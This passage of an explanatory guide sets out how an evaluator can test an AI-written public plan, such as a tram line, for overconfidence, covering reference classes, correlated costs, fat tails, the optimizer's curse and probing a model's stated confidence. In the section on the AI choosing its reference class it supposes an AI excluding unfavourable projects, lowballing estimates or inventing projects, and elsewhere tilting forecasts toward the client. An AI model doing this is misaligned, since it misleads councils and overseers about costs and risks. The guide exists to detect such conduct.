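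The drop from 38% to 5% is weaker evidence than it looks. The 38% is the published average from a 2002 review of 50 large public projects, and the Department for Transport notes that these were not specifically transport projects. The comparison with the United States is better, but 35 of the 39 British projects were roads. Among roads alone, with both countries' budgets adjusted to P70, the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.085). Park also left out cancelled projects and any cost increases before final approval, a stage the AI's plan has yet to go through.

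Larger budgets also reduce measured overruns even if forecasting doesn't improve. British outcomes still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The policy seems to have made budgets about right on average, but it did not make individual project costs predictable. An AI that used the method to correct its central estimate but gave a narrow range around it would still be overconfident.

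*Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency* (Sing, Kazeem and colleagues, 2026) compared reference-class estimates with item-by-item risk analysis on 33 completed projects in Hong Kong. The mean error was −1.25% for reference-class estimates at P70 and −7.53% at P80, compared with −17.16% for risk analysis. A negative error must mean that the estimate was too high, because the error is more negative at P80, where the allowance is larger. Using reference classes therefore mainly corrected excessive caution in these projects.

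A mean error close to zero can hide large errors in both directions. Reference classes were closer than risk analysis to the actual cost in only 18 of the 33 projects. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to reference classes would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Risk analysis did better on drainage works. Sing and colleagues propose using both methods together. A large disagreement between the two estimates would be a good reason for an evaluator to look for a missing risk.

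It is fairer to test a reference class on projects that were not used to build it. Researchers in Turkey built one from three-quarters of 420 public building projects and used it to predict the cost of the rest. Its predictions were more accurate than the original estimates, and they were most useful before detailed design, when an AI is likely to be writing its plan. Once the design was finished, some statistical models did better.

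Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found the results favourable overall but mixed. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from the method because its forecasts were already good. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement, which its author attributed to the politics of producing the estimates. For 57 dams financed by the World Bank, uplifts would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. An evaluator who always chooses the most pessimistic class will reject good projects more often.

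### Planners who expect the correction

A planner who knows that an uplift is coming can lower the estimate in advance. If the council will accept no more than £1.1bn after a 56% uplift, an estimate of £705m gets the tram approved. An AI told to keep the final figure below £1.1bn could do the same by assuming the lowest plausible cost for each item.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how well the method would work against deliberate distortion. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential there, because planners who want to mislead have no interest in an accurate forecast, and he called for penalties and independent review. Kahneman told Park that it would still help if an independent body applied it, because the planner's motives don't affect the outcomes of past projects. But the uplift multiplies the planner's own estimate, which can still be biased.

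An evaluator can avoid that weakness by comparing actual costs instead of overruns. Suppose the tram line is 20 kilometres long, so the AI's estimate is £50m per kilometre. If comparable finished lines cost £60m to £100m per kilometre in today's prices, the evaluator would expect a total of £1.2bn to £2.0bn, regardless of the AI's estimate.

Published overruns measure the errors of human planners, and an AI's errors may differ. If the AI has already raised its figure to account for trams going over budget, adding an uplift based on past overruns would count the same risk twice. The evaluator should therefore ask for the estimate without any allowances and for a list of those the AI added. Until AI-planned tram lines have opened, the human record is the best available default. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if planners have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their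 colleagues did, and an AI should have to meet the same standard.

### Large allowances and unknown causes

A generous budget can raise costs. Flyvbjerg concedes that projects tend to spend reserves because they are available, and recommends tight contracts and continued cost control. The Department for Transport partly avoids the problem by using its uplifts only to decide whether a scheme is worth building, while a separate risk analysis determines the contingency in the budget. The council could use the £2.21bn estimate to decide whether the tram is worth building, but give the project team a much smaller budget and keep control of the rest.

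Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that a budget uplift of 20% to 30%, set as a political compromise because sponsors won't accept more, might be too small to cover the likely overrun but large enough to encourage extra spending. These problems don't affect the percentile test, because it doesn't require anyone to increase a budget.

Critics also object that a reference class shows how much past projects overran but not why. This matters when a plan removes a known cause of overruns. If the city has mapped every pipe under the route, the tram should be less risky than a line built without that mapping. Cantarelli and colleagues find no accepted way to convert such precautions into a smaller uplift. The best approach is to look within the class for projects that took the same precaution. If 40 past projects mapped their pipes before estimating, and their P80 overrun was 45%, the evaluator can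 use 45% instead of 60%. If nobody recorded which projects did so, the evaluator can only reduce the uplift modestly and explain why.

Critics also point out that past data can't cover surprises that no past project encountered. This is a reason to make the plan's range wider than the reference class suggests, so it doesn't justify a much narrower one.

### Health and economic programmes

Hardly anyone has tested reference-class forecasting outside construction and engineering, but there is some encouraging evidence from politics. According to the UK government's 2020 update, a study of 399 people who forecast political events found that training in probability made them more accurate, and that using comparison classes contributed most. The participants were predicting whether events would happen, whereas a health plan also requires predicting the size of an effect.

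It often helps to divide a health programme's plan into parts that each have their own reference class. The Department for Transport does this for mixed projects, applying a different uplift to each part and adding up the results. Suppose a regional health plan includes £100m for clinics and £40m for a records system. The department's early-stage uplifts are 70% for buildings (a broad category that includes stations and concert halls) and 69% for IT. Applying them raises the total from £140m to about £238m. The evaluator can add the results because these uplifts are averages. Adding the 80th-percentile estimates for two parts would generally not give the 80th percentile of the total.

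The programme's effect on patients needs a different reference class, which the evaluator can define by how the programme is supposed to work. If the plan pays hospitals to join a voluntary savings scheme, the Medicare innovation centre's record is a natural starting point. Six of its 49 evaluated schemes (12%) produced statistically significant savings. Some of the others may have saved amounts too small to detect, so the share that saved anything is probably higher. Even so, 12% is far below a plan's claim that savings are "90% likely".

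Economic plans are harder to compare with past cases because no two recessions or tax reforms are alike. An evaluator can instead use the past errors of forecasts for the same quantity over the same period. If a finance ministry's two-year forecasts of unemployment usually missed by more than a percentage point, a plan that forecasts it to within half a point needs an explanation. The evaluator shouldn't treat ten forecasts made during one recession as ten independent cases, since a single shock may have caused the errors in all of them. Forecast errors also show only how uncertain overall unemployment is, so estimating the policy's own effect requires evidence from comparable policies.

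If several imperfect reference classes produce different results, the evaluator should report the range rather than an average. A plan that fails the percentile test in every class is probably overconfident, even if none of the classes closely matches the plan.

### Plans without precedent

A plan may seem unprecedented only because its authors have never done anything similar. Flyvbjerg points out that most projects are new to the people in charge but use familiar technology, and argues that these projects gain most from the outside view. Hundreds of other cities have built trams, even if the tram in the plan is the city's first.

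Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to compare such plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. Similarly, an evaluator might compare a plan to run a city's entire bus network without drivers with other first attempts to automate a public service. The evaluator would have to include abandoned attempts, which have no final cost but do show how often such projects fail.

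Such a class can't give a precise P80, but it can set a minimum width for the range. A city's range for a new kind of transport should be at least as wide as the range for ordinary railways, because being first doesn't reduce uncertainty. Planners can still use separate classes for the familiar parts of the project, such as depots and vehicles, which limits most of the guesswork to the new parts. If those new parts decide whether the plan is worthwhile, planners may have to say that they can't forecast the outcome until they have run a trial.

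### When the AI chooses the class

An AI can gather a reference class in minutes, but it can just as quickly find one that supports its plan. Suppose it finds twelve finished tram lines, whose overruns were −5%, 0%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 38%, 45%, 60%, 90% and 140%. At least 80% of them overran by 60% or less, so the tram's P80 is £1.60bn. The AI then removes the four worst as "exceptional", because two lines' contractors went bankrupt, one line struck an unmapped sewer and one council changed the route. Each reason sounds sensible, but together the exclusions lower the P80 to £1.30bn.

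All four reasons describe things that happened after the estimate. The new tram could suffer any of them, so they are part of the risk the class is supposed to measure. An AI should be allowed to exclude a project only for something planners knew when they made the estimate, such as a long tunnel on a line that otherwise resembles the new tram line.

The evaluator should therefore fix the criteria before anyone looks at the outcomes. The criteria might cover the type of line, its length, the share of the route on existing streets, the period, and the stage of the estimate. Fixing them first is enough to keep a human researcher from selecting projects by outcome, but not an AI, which may have read about the famous failures in training and could choose criteria that leave them out. A person or a different model should write the criteria, and someone other than the plan's author should collect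 the costs. Cantarelli and colleagues similarly recommend separating the team that makes an estimate from the team that adjusts it.

The AI should also give the evaluator the full list of projects it considered, with the final cost of each and the reason for any exclusion. If the excluded projects overran by far more than the others, as in the example, the evaluator should examine those reasons closely. The evaluator should also check a few entries against published accounts, because an AI can invent projects.

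Finally, the evaluator should vary the reference class by relaxing one criterion at a time and by leaving out one project at a time. In the example, removing only the line with the 60% overrun lowers the tram's P80 from £1.60bn to £1.45bn, so the evaluator should not quote the P80 to the nearest £10m. This sensitivity does not make the AI's upper bound of £1.10bn more credible. Only four of the twelve lines overran by 10% or less, and half of the eight that remain after the AI's exclusions overran by more than 10%.

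## Combining the uncertainty of a plan's parts

A plan can be overconfident as a whole even if every part looks reasonable. Comparing the tram plan with finished lines can show that its range is too narrow, but not why. Sometimes the author has combined sensible estimates incorrectly, and an evaluator can find that error by redoing the arithmetic.

### Five steps at 90%

The tram opens only if five steps all succeed, and the AI gives each a 90% chance. If the steps are independent, meaning that success in one doesn't change the chance of success in another, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

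If nobody knows how the steps depend on each other, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It can't exceed 90%, because all five steps can't succeed more often than the grant alone does. It reaches 90% only if the steps always fail together. For the lower bound, the evaluator adds up the chances of failure. Five failures at 10% each make 50%, and the chance of at least one failure can't be higher than that, because the sum counts any case with two failures twice. All five steps therefore succeed at least 50% of the time. The chance falls to exactly 50% only if no two steps ever fail together. For n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is

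max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If a plan has five independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, the chance that all five succeed is 59%. The chance is higher if each step is still 90% likely to succeed but the steps share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hostile council takes over and blocks every step, and that the steps are otherwise independent. For each step to be 90% likely overall, it must be 94.7% likely under a friendly council. The overall chance that all five succeed is then 72%.

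The AI may also have meant that each step is 90% likely to succeed if the previous steps have succeeded. In that case the plan has a 59% chance of success however the steps depend on each other, because the probability that all the steps succeed is the product of these conditional probabilities. The evaluator should ask the AI which meaning it intended.

Even in the best case, the plan has a 10% chance of failure. If the steps are independent, each would need to be about 96% likely to succeed for the plan to have an 80% chance of success. The bounds also assume that the AI's 90% estimate for each step is correct. If each step is really 80% likely to succeed, the plan's chance of success with independent steps falls to 33%.

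Schedules have the same problem when several jobs run at once, because the line can't open until the slowest job is finished. If the track, the depot and the trams each have an 80% chance of being ready by a certain month, and their delays are independent, there is only a 51% chance that all three will be ready by then.

### Costs that rise together

Shared causes make the tram more likely to open, but they make its total cost harder to predict. Suppose the £1.0bn consists of ten work packages, such as the track and the depot, each costing £100m with a standard deviation of £20m. The variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

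Var(total) = Σσᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of package i, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between packages i and j, and the second sum covers each pair once. Correlation is 0 when the costs have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. If all n packages have the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the total's standard deviation is

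σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For the tram, with bell-shaped distributions, this gives:

| Correlation between packages | Standard deviation of total | 80% interval | Chance of exceeding £1.10bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £63m | £0.92bn to £1.08bn | 6% |
| 0.3 | £122m | £0.84bn to £1.16bn | 21% |
| 0.5 | £148m | £0.81bn to £1.19bn | 25% |
| 1 | £200m | £0.74bn to £1.26bn | 31% |

The AI's interval is £150m wide, close to the £162m it would be if the packages were independent. The AI may have estimated each package sensibly but ignored the correlations between them.

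To see why correlation matters so much, suppose half of each package's variance comes from regional construction wages and half from problems specific to that package, which makes the correlation between any two packages 0.5. The specific problems mostly cancel out and contribute a standard deviation of only £45m to the total. Wages affect all ten packages in the same direction, so they contribute £141m.

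A Monte Carlo simulation, which adds up randomly drawn package costs thousands of times, can hide this effect. If it draws the costs independently, it may combine high wages for the track with low wages for the depot in the same total, although both use the same workforce. Highs and lows then cancel more than they would in reality. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* warns that leaving correlation out gives "a false sense of confidence". The omission hardly changes the median, so a reviewer who checks only the central estimate won't notice the error.

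Ten packages have 45 pairs, and there is rarely enough data to estimate a correlation for each, so analysts often use a default value. GAO cites a US government handbook that recommends 0.3 and papers that suggest 0.25, 0.45 or 0.63. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, shows how arbitrary these values can be. He looked for the default that would minimize the average percentage error if the true correlation could be anything from 0 to 1. For large numbers of items, this was about 0.25 when he divided the error by the true standard deviation and 0.63 when he divided it by the assumed one. Prieto (2021), in *An Overview of Correlation*, considers 0.3 to 0.6 normal for large construction programmes.

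An evaluator can avoid guessing the correlations between packages by simulating their shared causes directly. For example, each run would draw one wage level and apply it to every package. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator should try several correlations and see whether the decision changes.

Splitting the estimate into more items makes the error worse. If the AI divides the same £1.0bn into 1,000 items of £1m, each with a standard deviation of 20%, and treats them as independent, the total's standard deviation falls to about £6m. The 80% interval is then only £16m wide, although the city has learned nothing new about the tram. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of items, the standard deviation would still be about £141m. An AI can write 1,000 cost items as easily as ten, so a long cost table doesn't justify a narrow range.

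Adding up cautious budgets causes the opposite error. The P80 of each package is about £117m, so ten P80 budgets come to £1.17bn. That total is at about P87 if the packages have a correlation of 0.5, and above P99 if they are independent. Murray and Savage (2024), in *Applying Probability Management to Cost Overruns*, propose storing each reference-class forecast as a long list of simulated outcomes, so that a planner can add subprojects run by run and read the percentile from the totals. The lists still have to reflect any causes that the subprojects share.

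Correlation explains only part of the tram's overconfidence. Even with perfect correlation, the P90 is £1.26bn, while the P80 for early rail estimates was £2.21bn. If the tram is a typical rail project, the packages' own estimates must therefore be too low, too narrow or both. GAO reports that experts identify at most 70% of the possible range. One remedy it describes is to treat an expert's minimum and maximum as P15 and P85, which leaves a 30% chance of a result outside them.

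### When averages are unreliable

A standard deviation is also a poor summary of risk when a few projects go disastrously wrong. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that overruns followed a power law across 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. In the tail of such a distribution, the chance of an overrun larger than x is proportional to x^−α, so a smaller α means more extreme overruns. Doubling x halves that chance when α is 1 and cuts it to an eighth when α is 3.

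If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists IT overruns among the cases where α can be 1 or less. Real projects have finite costs because someone eventually cancels those that keep overrunning, but a sample's average may not settle down as researchers add projects, because one new disaster can change it a lot. A small sample usually contains too few disasters, so its average is too low. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), 92% of observations are below the true mean for some power laws.

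In the IT figures from strategy+business, 18% of projects overran by more than 50%, and those overruns averaged 447%. About one project in 26 would overrun by more than 200% under a power law that fits both figures (α of about 1.13), compared with about one in 8,000 under a bell-shaped distribution with a median overrun of zero and the same 18% above 50%.

The evidence for such extreme tails is strongest for IT. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) finds that overruns are smaller and less heavy-tailed in projects designed around repeated modules than in other types of project. The shape of the tail is hard to determine because few projects fall in it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention an earlier study of 106 software projects whose delays seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed but has a finite mean and variance.

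An evaluator can report the risk usefully without determining the shape of the tail by using percentiles, which are much more stable than averages. The twelve tram lines in the earlier example had a mean overrun of 37% and a P80 of 60%. If the worst line had overrun by 1,400% instead of 140%, the mean would have risen to 142%, but the P80 would have stayed at 60%.

P80 alone doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are. The evaluator should also report the chance of exceeding the cost at which the tram stops being worth building, and the chance of exceeding the most the city could pay. Twelve lines are too few to support a P99, so the evaluator should report the largest known overrun and the number of projects it was drawn from, rather than a precise figure for the extreme. The evaluator should also check whether any simulation sets a maximum cost for each package. If it does, no run can exceed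 the sum of those maximums, however many runs there are.

### The best of many drafts

Suppose an AI drafts ten versions of the tram plan and presents the one with the highest estimated benefit. Even if all ten estimates are unbiased, the highest one will usually be too high. An estimate can be high because the plan is good or because the error was favourable, and picking the highest estimate selects for both. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

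*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when an AI chooses the plan with the highest estimated benefit, that estimate is on average at least as high as the plan's true benefit. Call the chosen plan C and the plan with the highest true benefit B. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, and C's true benefit is no higher than B's. C's error, meaning its estimate minus its true benefit, is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error is zero on average, so C's average error is zero or more.

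The curse is greatest when the plans are equally good, because luck alone then decides which one wins. For ten such plans with independent, bell-shaped errors, Smith and Winkler calculate that the winner's estimate will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the estimation error. Suppose each version of the tram would really bring £1.2bn in benefits, and the estimates have a standard deviation of £200m:

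| Number of drafts | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Average estimate for the winner | Coverage of the winner's 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £1.20bn | 80% |
| 3 | 0.85 | £1.37bn | 73% |
| 10 | 1.54 | £1.51bn | 35% |
| 30 | 2.04 | £1.61bn | 4% |

If the tram costs £1.3bn over its lifetime, a council choosing from ten drafts would expect to gain about £210m but would lose £100m.

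The last column shows that selection also makes prediction intervals unreliable. Each draft's interval has the right width, and its lower end is above the true benefit only 10% of the time. But the winner's interval contains the true benefit only if the lower ends of all ten intervals are below it, and the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

Gelman (2026), in a blog post called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the winner may still be the right plan to choose even though its estimated value is too high. The error matters most when the council compares the winner with an option that wasn't among the plans it ranked, such as building nothing.

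The optimizer's curse is weaker when the plans differ in their true benefits. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of estimation error apart. The expected overestimate for the chosen option is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when the three options are equal. The 0.54 figure replaces the 0.22 in the original paper.

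Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all ten drafts use the same population forecast and it is too high, every estimate rises, but the ranking may not change. When drafts share assumptions, selection may therefore inflate the winner's estimate less, but that estimate may still be badly wrong because it contains the shared error.

### Correcting the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains, is to combine each estimate with a prior, a view of how good such plans usually are. If the true benefits and the errors both have bell-shaped distributions, the corrected estimate is

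m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here V is the draft's estimate, m is the average true benefit of plans of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true benefits, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. The correction moves the estimate towards m, and moves it further when the estimates are less reliable.

If m is £1.2bn, τ is £100m and σ is £200m, the weight w is 0.2. An estimate of £1.6bn then shrinks to £1.28bn, just below the £1.3bn cost. If the plans were all equally good, τ and w would be zero and the corrected estimate would be m, whatever the original estimate was.

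The correction can also change which plan ranks highest. If one draft's estimate is £1.7bn with an error of £200m, the correction shrinks it to £1.30bn. If a better-researched draft's estimate is £1.5bn with an error of £100m, it shrinks only to £1.35bn. Without the correction, the council would choose the first draft mainly because its estimate was less reliable.

The formula assumes that the estimates were unbiased before selection, that their errors were independent, and that m, τ and σ are correct. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the bias disappears only if the prior matches reality. People usually choose a prior that is too wide, which leaves some of the bias. For the tram, the evaluator should base m on the benefits of finished lines instead of letting the AI supply it.

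Companies that run many experiments can get a prior more easily, by estimating it from the experiments themselves. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Meta developed for its product tests, which estimates the prior this way and adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In simulations and real-world evaluations, it reduced bias and improved interval coverage more than existing methods did. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective, so a method that accurately estimates the winner's value may not be the best for limiting regret over the choice.

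A city that lacks a good prior can use a second estimate instead. The AI chooses the winning draft using one set of estimates, and somebody else then estimates that draft's benefits without seeing the AI's figure. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the second estimate is free of the curse if it is unbiased and its error is independent of the first estimate's error. Running the same model again doesn't make the errors independent, because the model may repeat the favourable mistake that made the draft win.

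The shrinkage formula doesn't include the number of drafts, but the discarded drafts help the evaluator estimate m, τ and σ. They would be irrelevant if the evaluator knew these values exactly. If the drafts' errors are independent, the variance of their estimates should be about τ² + σ². Suppose fifty drafts have estimates with a standard deviation of £224m, and past forecasts suggest that σ is £200m. Then τ is about £100m. The evaluator also needs the other drafts to tell whether £1.6bn is a typical estimate or the highest of fifty.

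An AI plan's record should therefore include the number of drafts, the estimate for each, and the rule for choosing between them. It should also count options the AI evaluated without writing a full plan, and drafts the client rejected. An optimizer that tries 10,000 combinations of stops and timetables has made 10,000 estimates, even if it produces only one document. Many of those estimates will share errors, so the table would overstate the curse, but the evaluator needs the record to judge by how much.

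### Measures that affect each other

Even correct arithmetic gives the wrong answer if the estimates ignore how the parts of a plan affect one another. Suppose a city plan includes the tram, 5,000 new homes and a hospital, which need 800, 1,500 and 700 builders at their peaks. Each cost estimate assumes that the project can hire at today's wages. If the peaks coincide and the region has only 2,000 builders available, the three projects can't all proceed on time at those costs. The evaluator should add up the demand for each scarce resource, year by year, and compare it with the supply. For a health plan, that might mean counting the nurses needed for home visits, vaccination and longer clinic hours. If several measures rely on the same reserve fund, the evaluator should count that money only once.

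Benefits can overlap as well. If home visits would prevent 10% of hospital admissions and a new drug would prevent another 10%, the two together might prevent 20% if they prevent different admissions, but only 10% if they prevent the same ones. An AI that simply adds the two figures is assuming there is no overlap without saying so. The total could exceed 20% if the visits made patients more likely to take the drug, but the AI would need evidence for that.

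People also respond to the plan. Suppose 100,000 cars enter the centre each day and 10,000 drivers switch to the tram. The roads become quicker, which attracts other drivers. If six new cars replace every ten that leave, traffic falls by 4% instead of 10%. An accurate forecast of how many drivers switch could therefore still lead planners to overestimate the fall in traffic.

Projects tend to spend whatever is available, which Prieto describes as "money allocated is money spent". This also means that savings on one package can't cover overruns on another. If none of the tram's ten packages returns any savings, each will cost on average about £8m more than its £100m estimate. The expected total rises to £1.08bn, even though every package estimate was unbiased. A simulation that lets savings offset overruns would miss the extra £80m.

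Some interactions appear only when something goes wrong, so a single correlation can't describe them. In a computer simulation by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, a problem in one component of an IT system spread to others that depended on it and caused very large overruns. The simulation shows that chain reactions could produce the observed power law, but not that they did. A chain reaction could also happen in the tram project. If moving the pipes takes six months longer than planned, the track contractor may leave for another job, and the new trams may arrive before there is a depot to hold them.

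An AI can easily miss interactions between a plan's measures if it estimates each measure separately and combines the results at the end. The evaluator should ask for a forecast of each measure's effect alone and a forecast of all the measures together. If the separate effects add up exactly to the plan's total, the AI has probably left out the interactions.

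## Asking the AI how sure it is, and how far to trust the answer

An evaluator can also ask the model that wrote the plan how sure it is. The model may give a much wider range for the tram's cost than the plan does, which would mean that the plan overstates the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect this, because the models' internal probabilities reflected uncertainty that their explanations left out. But a model's direct answers can be overconfident too, so their value depends on how often such answers have turned out to be right.

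### One claim at a time

The evaluator opens a new conversation for each key claim, with the model's memory and any custom instructions switched off, and asks for percentiles instead of a general level of confidence. For the cost, the request might read:

> A city of one million people is considering a 20-kilometre tram line, mostly on existing streets. If the city completes it, what will construction cost, in prices from the year of the council's vote? Give three figures: one with a 10% chance that the cost will be lower, one with an even chance either way, and one with a 10% chance that the cost will be higher.

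The definitions come from the claim table. The chance that the city abandons the line needs a separate question, because this one assumes completion.

A model's ranges can contain more of the actual outcomes when the request specifies a confidence level. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for ranges for quantities in the news, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. GPT-5.4's ranges contained 75% of the outcomes when the request specified a 90% interval and 68% when it left the level open. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 74% and 67%.

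The evaluator then asks the same question in another new conversation, this time with the finished plan attached. The answers might look like this:

| Source of the range | P10 | P50 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, without the plan | £0.95bn | £1.35bn | £2.10bn |
| Model, with the plan attached | £0.95bn | £1.05bn | £1.25bn |
| The plan itself | £0.95bn | £1.00bn | £1.10bn |

With the plan attached, the model's range is still twice as wide as the plan's, so the plan's range implies more certainty than the model's own answer does. The evaluator should also ask why reading the plan cut the model's range from £1.15bn to £0.30bn. By Kahneman and Tversky's rule for the width of an interval, a cut that large is justified only if forecasts based on such plans have a correlation of about 0.97 with actual costs. A ground survey or a signed contract might justify some narrowing, but eighty pages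 of the model's own reasoning would not, because they contain little information that the model didn't already have.

To find the cause, the evaluator can attach the plan with its cost figures removed. If the range stays wide until the evaluator restores the £1.0bn total, the model is probably copying that total rather than learning from the details. Some evidence of such copying comes from ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting that supplies prediction-market prices with some questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

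A model's estimate of its own confidence is risky to rely on when it comes from the conversation in which the model wrote the plan. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models 499 software tasks and asked them after every step how likely they were to succeed. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, partly because their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Several Sonnet models got better at telling successes from failures when they reviewed their finished work, so asking about the finished plan can still help identify its weakest claims.

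### Repeating and rewording the question

Answers vary between runs, so the evaluator should ask each question perhaps 20 times and take the median of each percentile. The spread of the repeated answers does not measure the uncertainty about the tram, and an evaluator who used it as a prediction interval would make the interval far too narrow. Vivalt had six models forecast the results of economic studies twice, using identical requests. GPT-6 Astra's two forecasts differed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations of the outcome, but its average error was 0.098, about nine times as large.

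Repeating a question doesn't remove errors that a model makes every time. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about the effects of 40 real policies, using five prompts and repeating each one ten times. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%.

Asking repeatedly may help more when the answer is a range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each answer from a model reflects only a random slice of the possibilities. If the slice holds 60% of the probability, an 80% interval drawn from it contains only 48% of the full distribution (0.8 × 0.6). The paper proposes asking many times, then taking the 10th percentile of the lower ends and the 90th percentile of the upper ends. In this example, the lower ends would be spread evenly between the 6th and 46th percentiles of the full distribution, so their 10th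 percentile would match that of the full distribution. The upper ends work the same way.

The mathematics is right, but it depends on the slices being random. If the model considers nearly the same slice every time, the pooled range will be hardly wider than a single range. The close agreement between repeated forecasts in Vivalt's study suggests this could happen.

Rewording is a better test of whether an answer is stable. Vivalt tried one prompt that asked for a reference class and another that asked for several scenarios, and neither improved accuracy consistently across models. In He's study, however, the prompt mattered a great deal. These are the results for the 26 policies where the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change:

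| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% |
| "Experienced econometrician" | 53% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93% |
| Structured list of causes and confounders | 94% |
| False claim that analysts agree on no effect | 34% |

Telling the models they were expert econometricians made them less accurate, and 65% of their errors under that prompt were answers of "no significant change". An evaluator should therefore avoid giving the model a role, and ask it to set out the causes before giving any figures. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but checking takes only a few minutes. If rewording the question moves the tram's P90 from £1.25bn to £1.60bn, the evaluator should not put much trust in either figure.

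### Checking that the answers fit together

Some sets of answers contradict each other, so they can't all be right, whatever happens to the tram. Qin and Andriushchenko mention earlier work by Paleka and colleagues that used such contradictions to judge AI forecasters without waiting for outcomes.

The simplest check is that the chance of all five steps succeeding can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one succeeding. If the model gives each step 90% and all five together 92%, at least one figure is wrong. An answer of 85% is possible, but only if the failures are closely linked. If each step has a 10% chance of failing, projects average half a failed step each. If only 15% of projects have any failure, those projects must average 3.3 failed steps. The evaluator should ask the model what could cause so many steps to fail together.

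A model's ranges can also contradict its probabilities. If it gives a P90 cost of £1.25bn and the evaluator asks in a separate conversation for the probability of a higher cost, the answer should be about 10%. An answer of 25% would mean that the range is too narrow by the model's own estimate.

Conditional questions provide another check. The overall chance of opening within five years should equal

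P(grant) × P(opens in time, given the grant) + P(no grant) × P(opens in time, given no grant)

If the model estimates a 90% chance of getting the grant, a 60% chance of opening on time with the grant, and no chance without it, the overall chance of opening on time is 54%. A direct estimate of 75% would contradict the other three estimates.

The range should also widen when the evaluator asks for more confidence. For a bell-shaped distribution, a 95% interval is about 1.5 times as wide as an 80% interval. Epstein and colleagues found that one small model, GPT-4o-mini, gave 90% intervals that contained the true value 63% of the time, 95% intervals that did so 59% of the time and 99% intervals that did so 64% of the time, so the stated level had almost no connection with the result. If an evaluator gets nearly the same range at every level, the percentages mean little.

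The evaluator should ask each of these questions in a separate conversation. If the model is asked about the five steps and the total together, it can multiply its estimates for the steps to get the total, which tests its arithmetic but not its forecasts. Small contradictions may be run-to-run variation, so the evaluator should compare medians over many runs.

Coherent answers can still be overconfident. A model that gives each of five steps a 99% chance of success, and all five together 95%, passes the first check, but few cities should be that sure of winning a grant and moving their pipes on time.

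### Changing who wants the tram

A model may give more favourable forecasts to someone who seems to want them. To test this, the evaluator asks the same question about the same plan three times, changing only the client. In the first version, the user works for the mayor who proposed the tram. In the second, the user works for a residents' group that opposes it, and in the third there is no client.

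Suppose the model's median estimate of the chance that the tram opens within five years is 70% when it advises the mayor, 55% when it has no client and 45% when it advises the opponents. The tram's prospects don't depend on who is asking, so the gap of 25 percentage points comes from the framing. The evaluator should compare ranges as well as medians, because the model might keep the same central cost estimate for the mayor but narrow the range around it.

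Varying the user's interest is better than varying the name of the organisation behind the plan. A transport authority's record of building six lines on time is a real reason for confidence, so a model that responds to the authority's name may be reasoning correctly.

The false-consensus prompt used by He comes close to a test of this kind. One invented sentence about what analysts believed cut accuracy from 72% to 34% on the three-way questions, where guessing would score 33%. A model should give some weight to agreement among real analysts, but these questions were about published research findings that the models usually got right without the sentence. A plan may contain many such sentences, such as "experts agree that modern trams open on schedule". The evaluator can delete them and see whether the model's figures change.

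Pressure from a particular client is also different from a general habit of sounding sure. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Michael and colleagues point out that this may increase stated confidence if people prefer assured answers. They cite earlier research for this but did not test it themselves. This would raise the figures for the mayor and the opponents alike, so only a comparison with actual outcomes could detect it, not the sponsor test.

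### Forecasts of trial results

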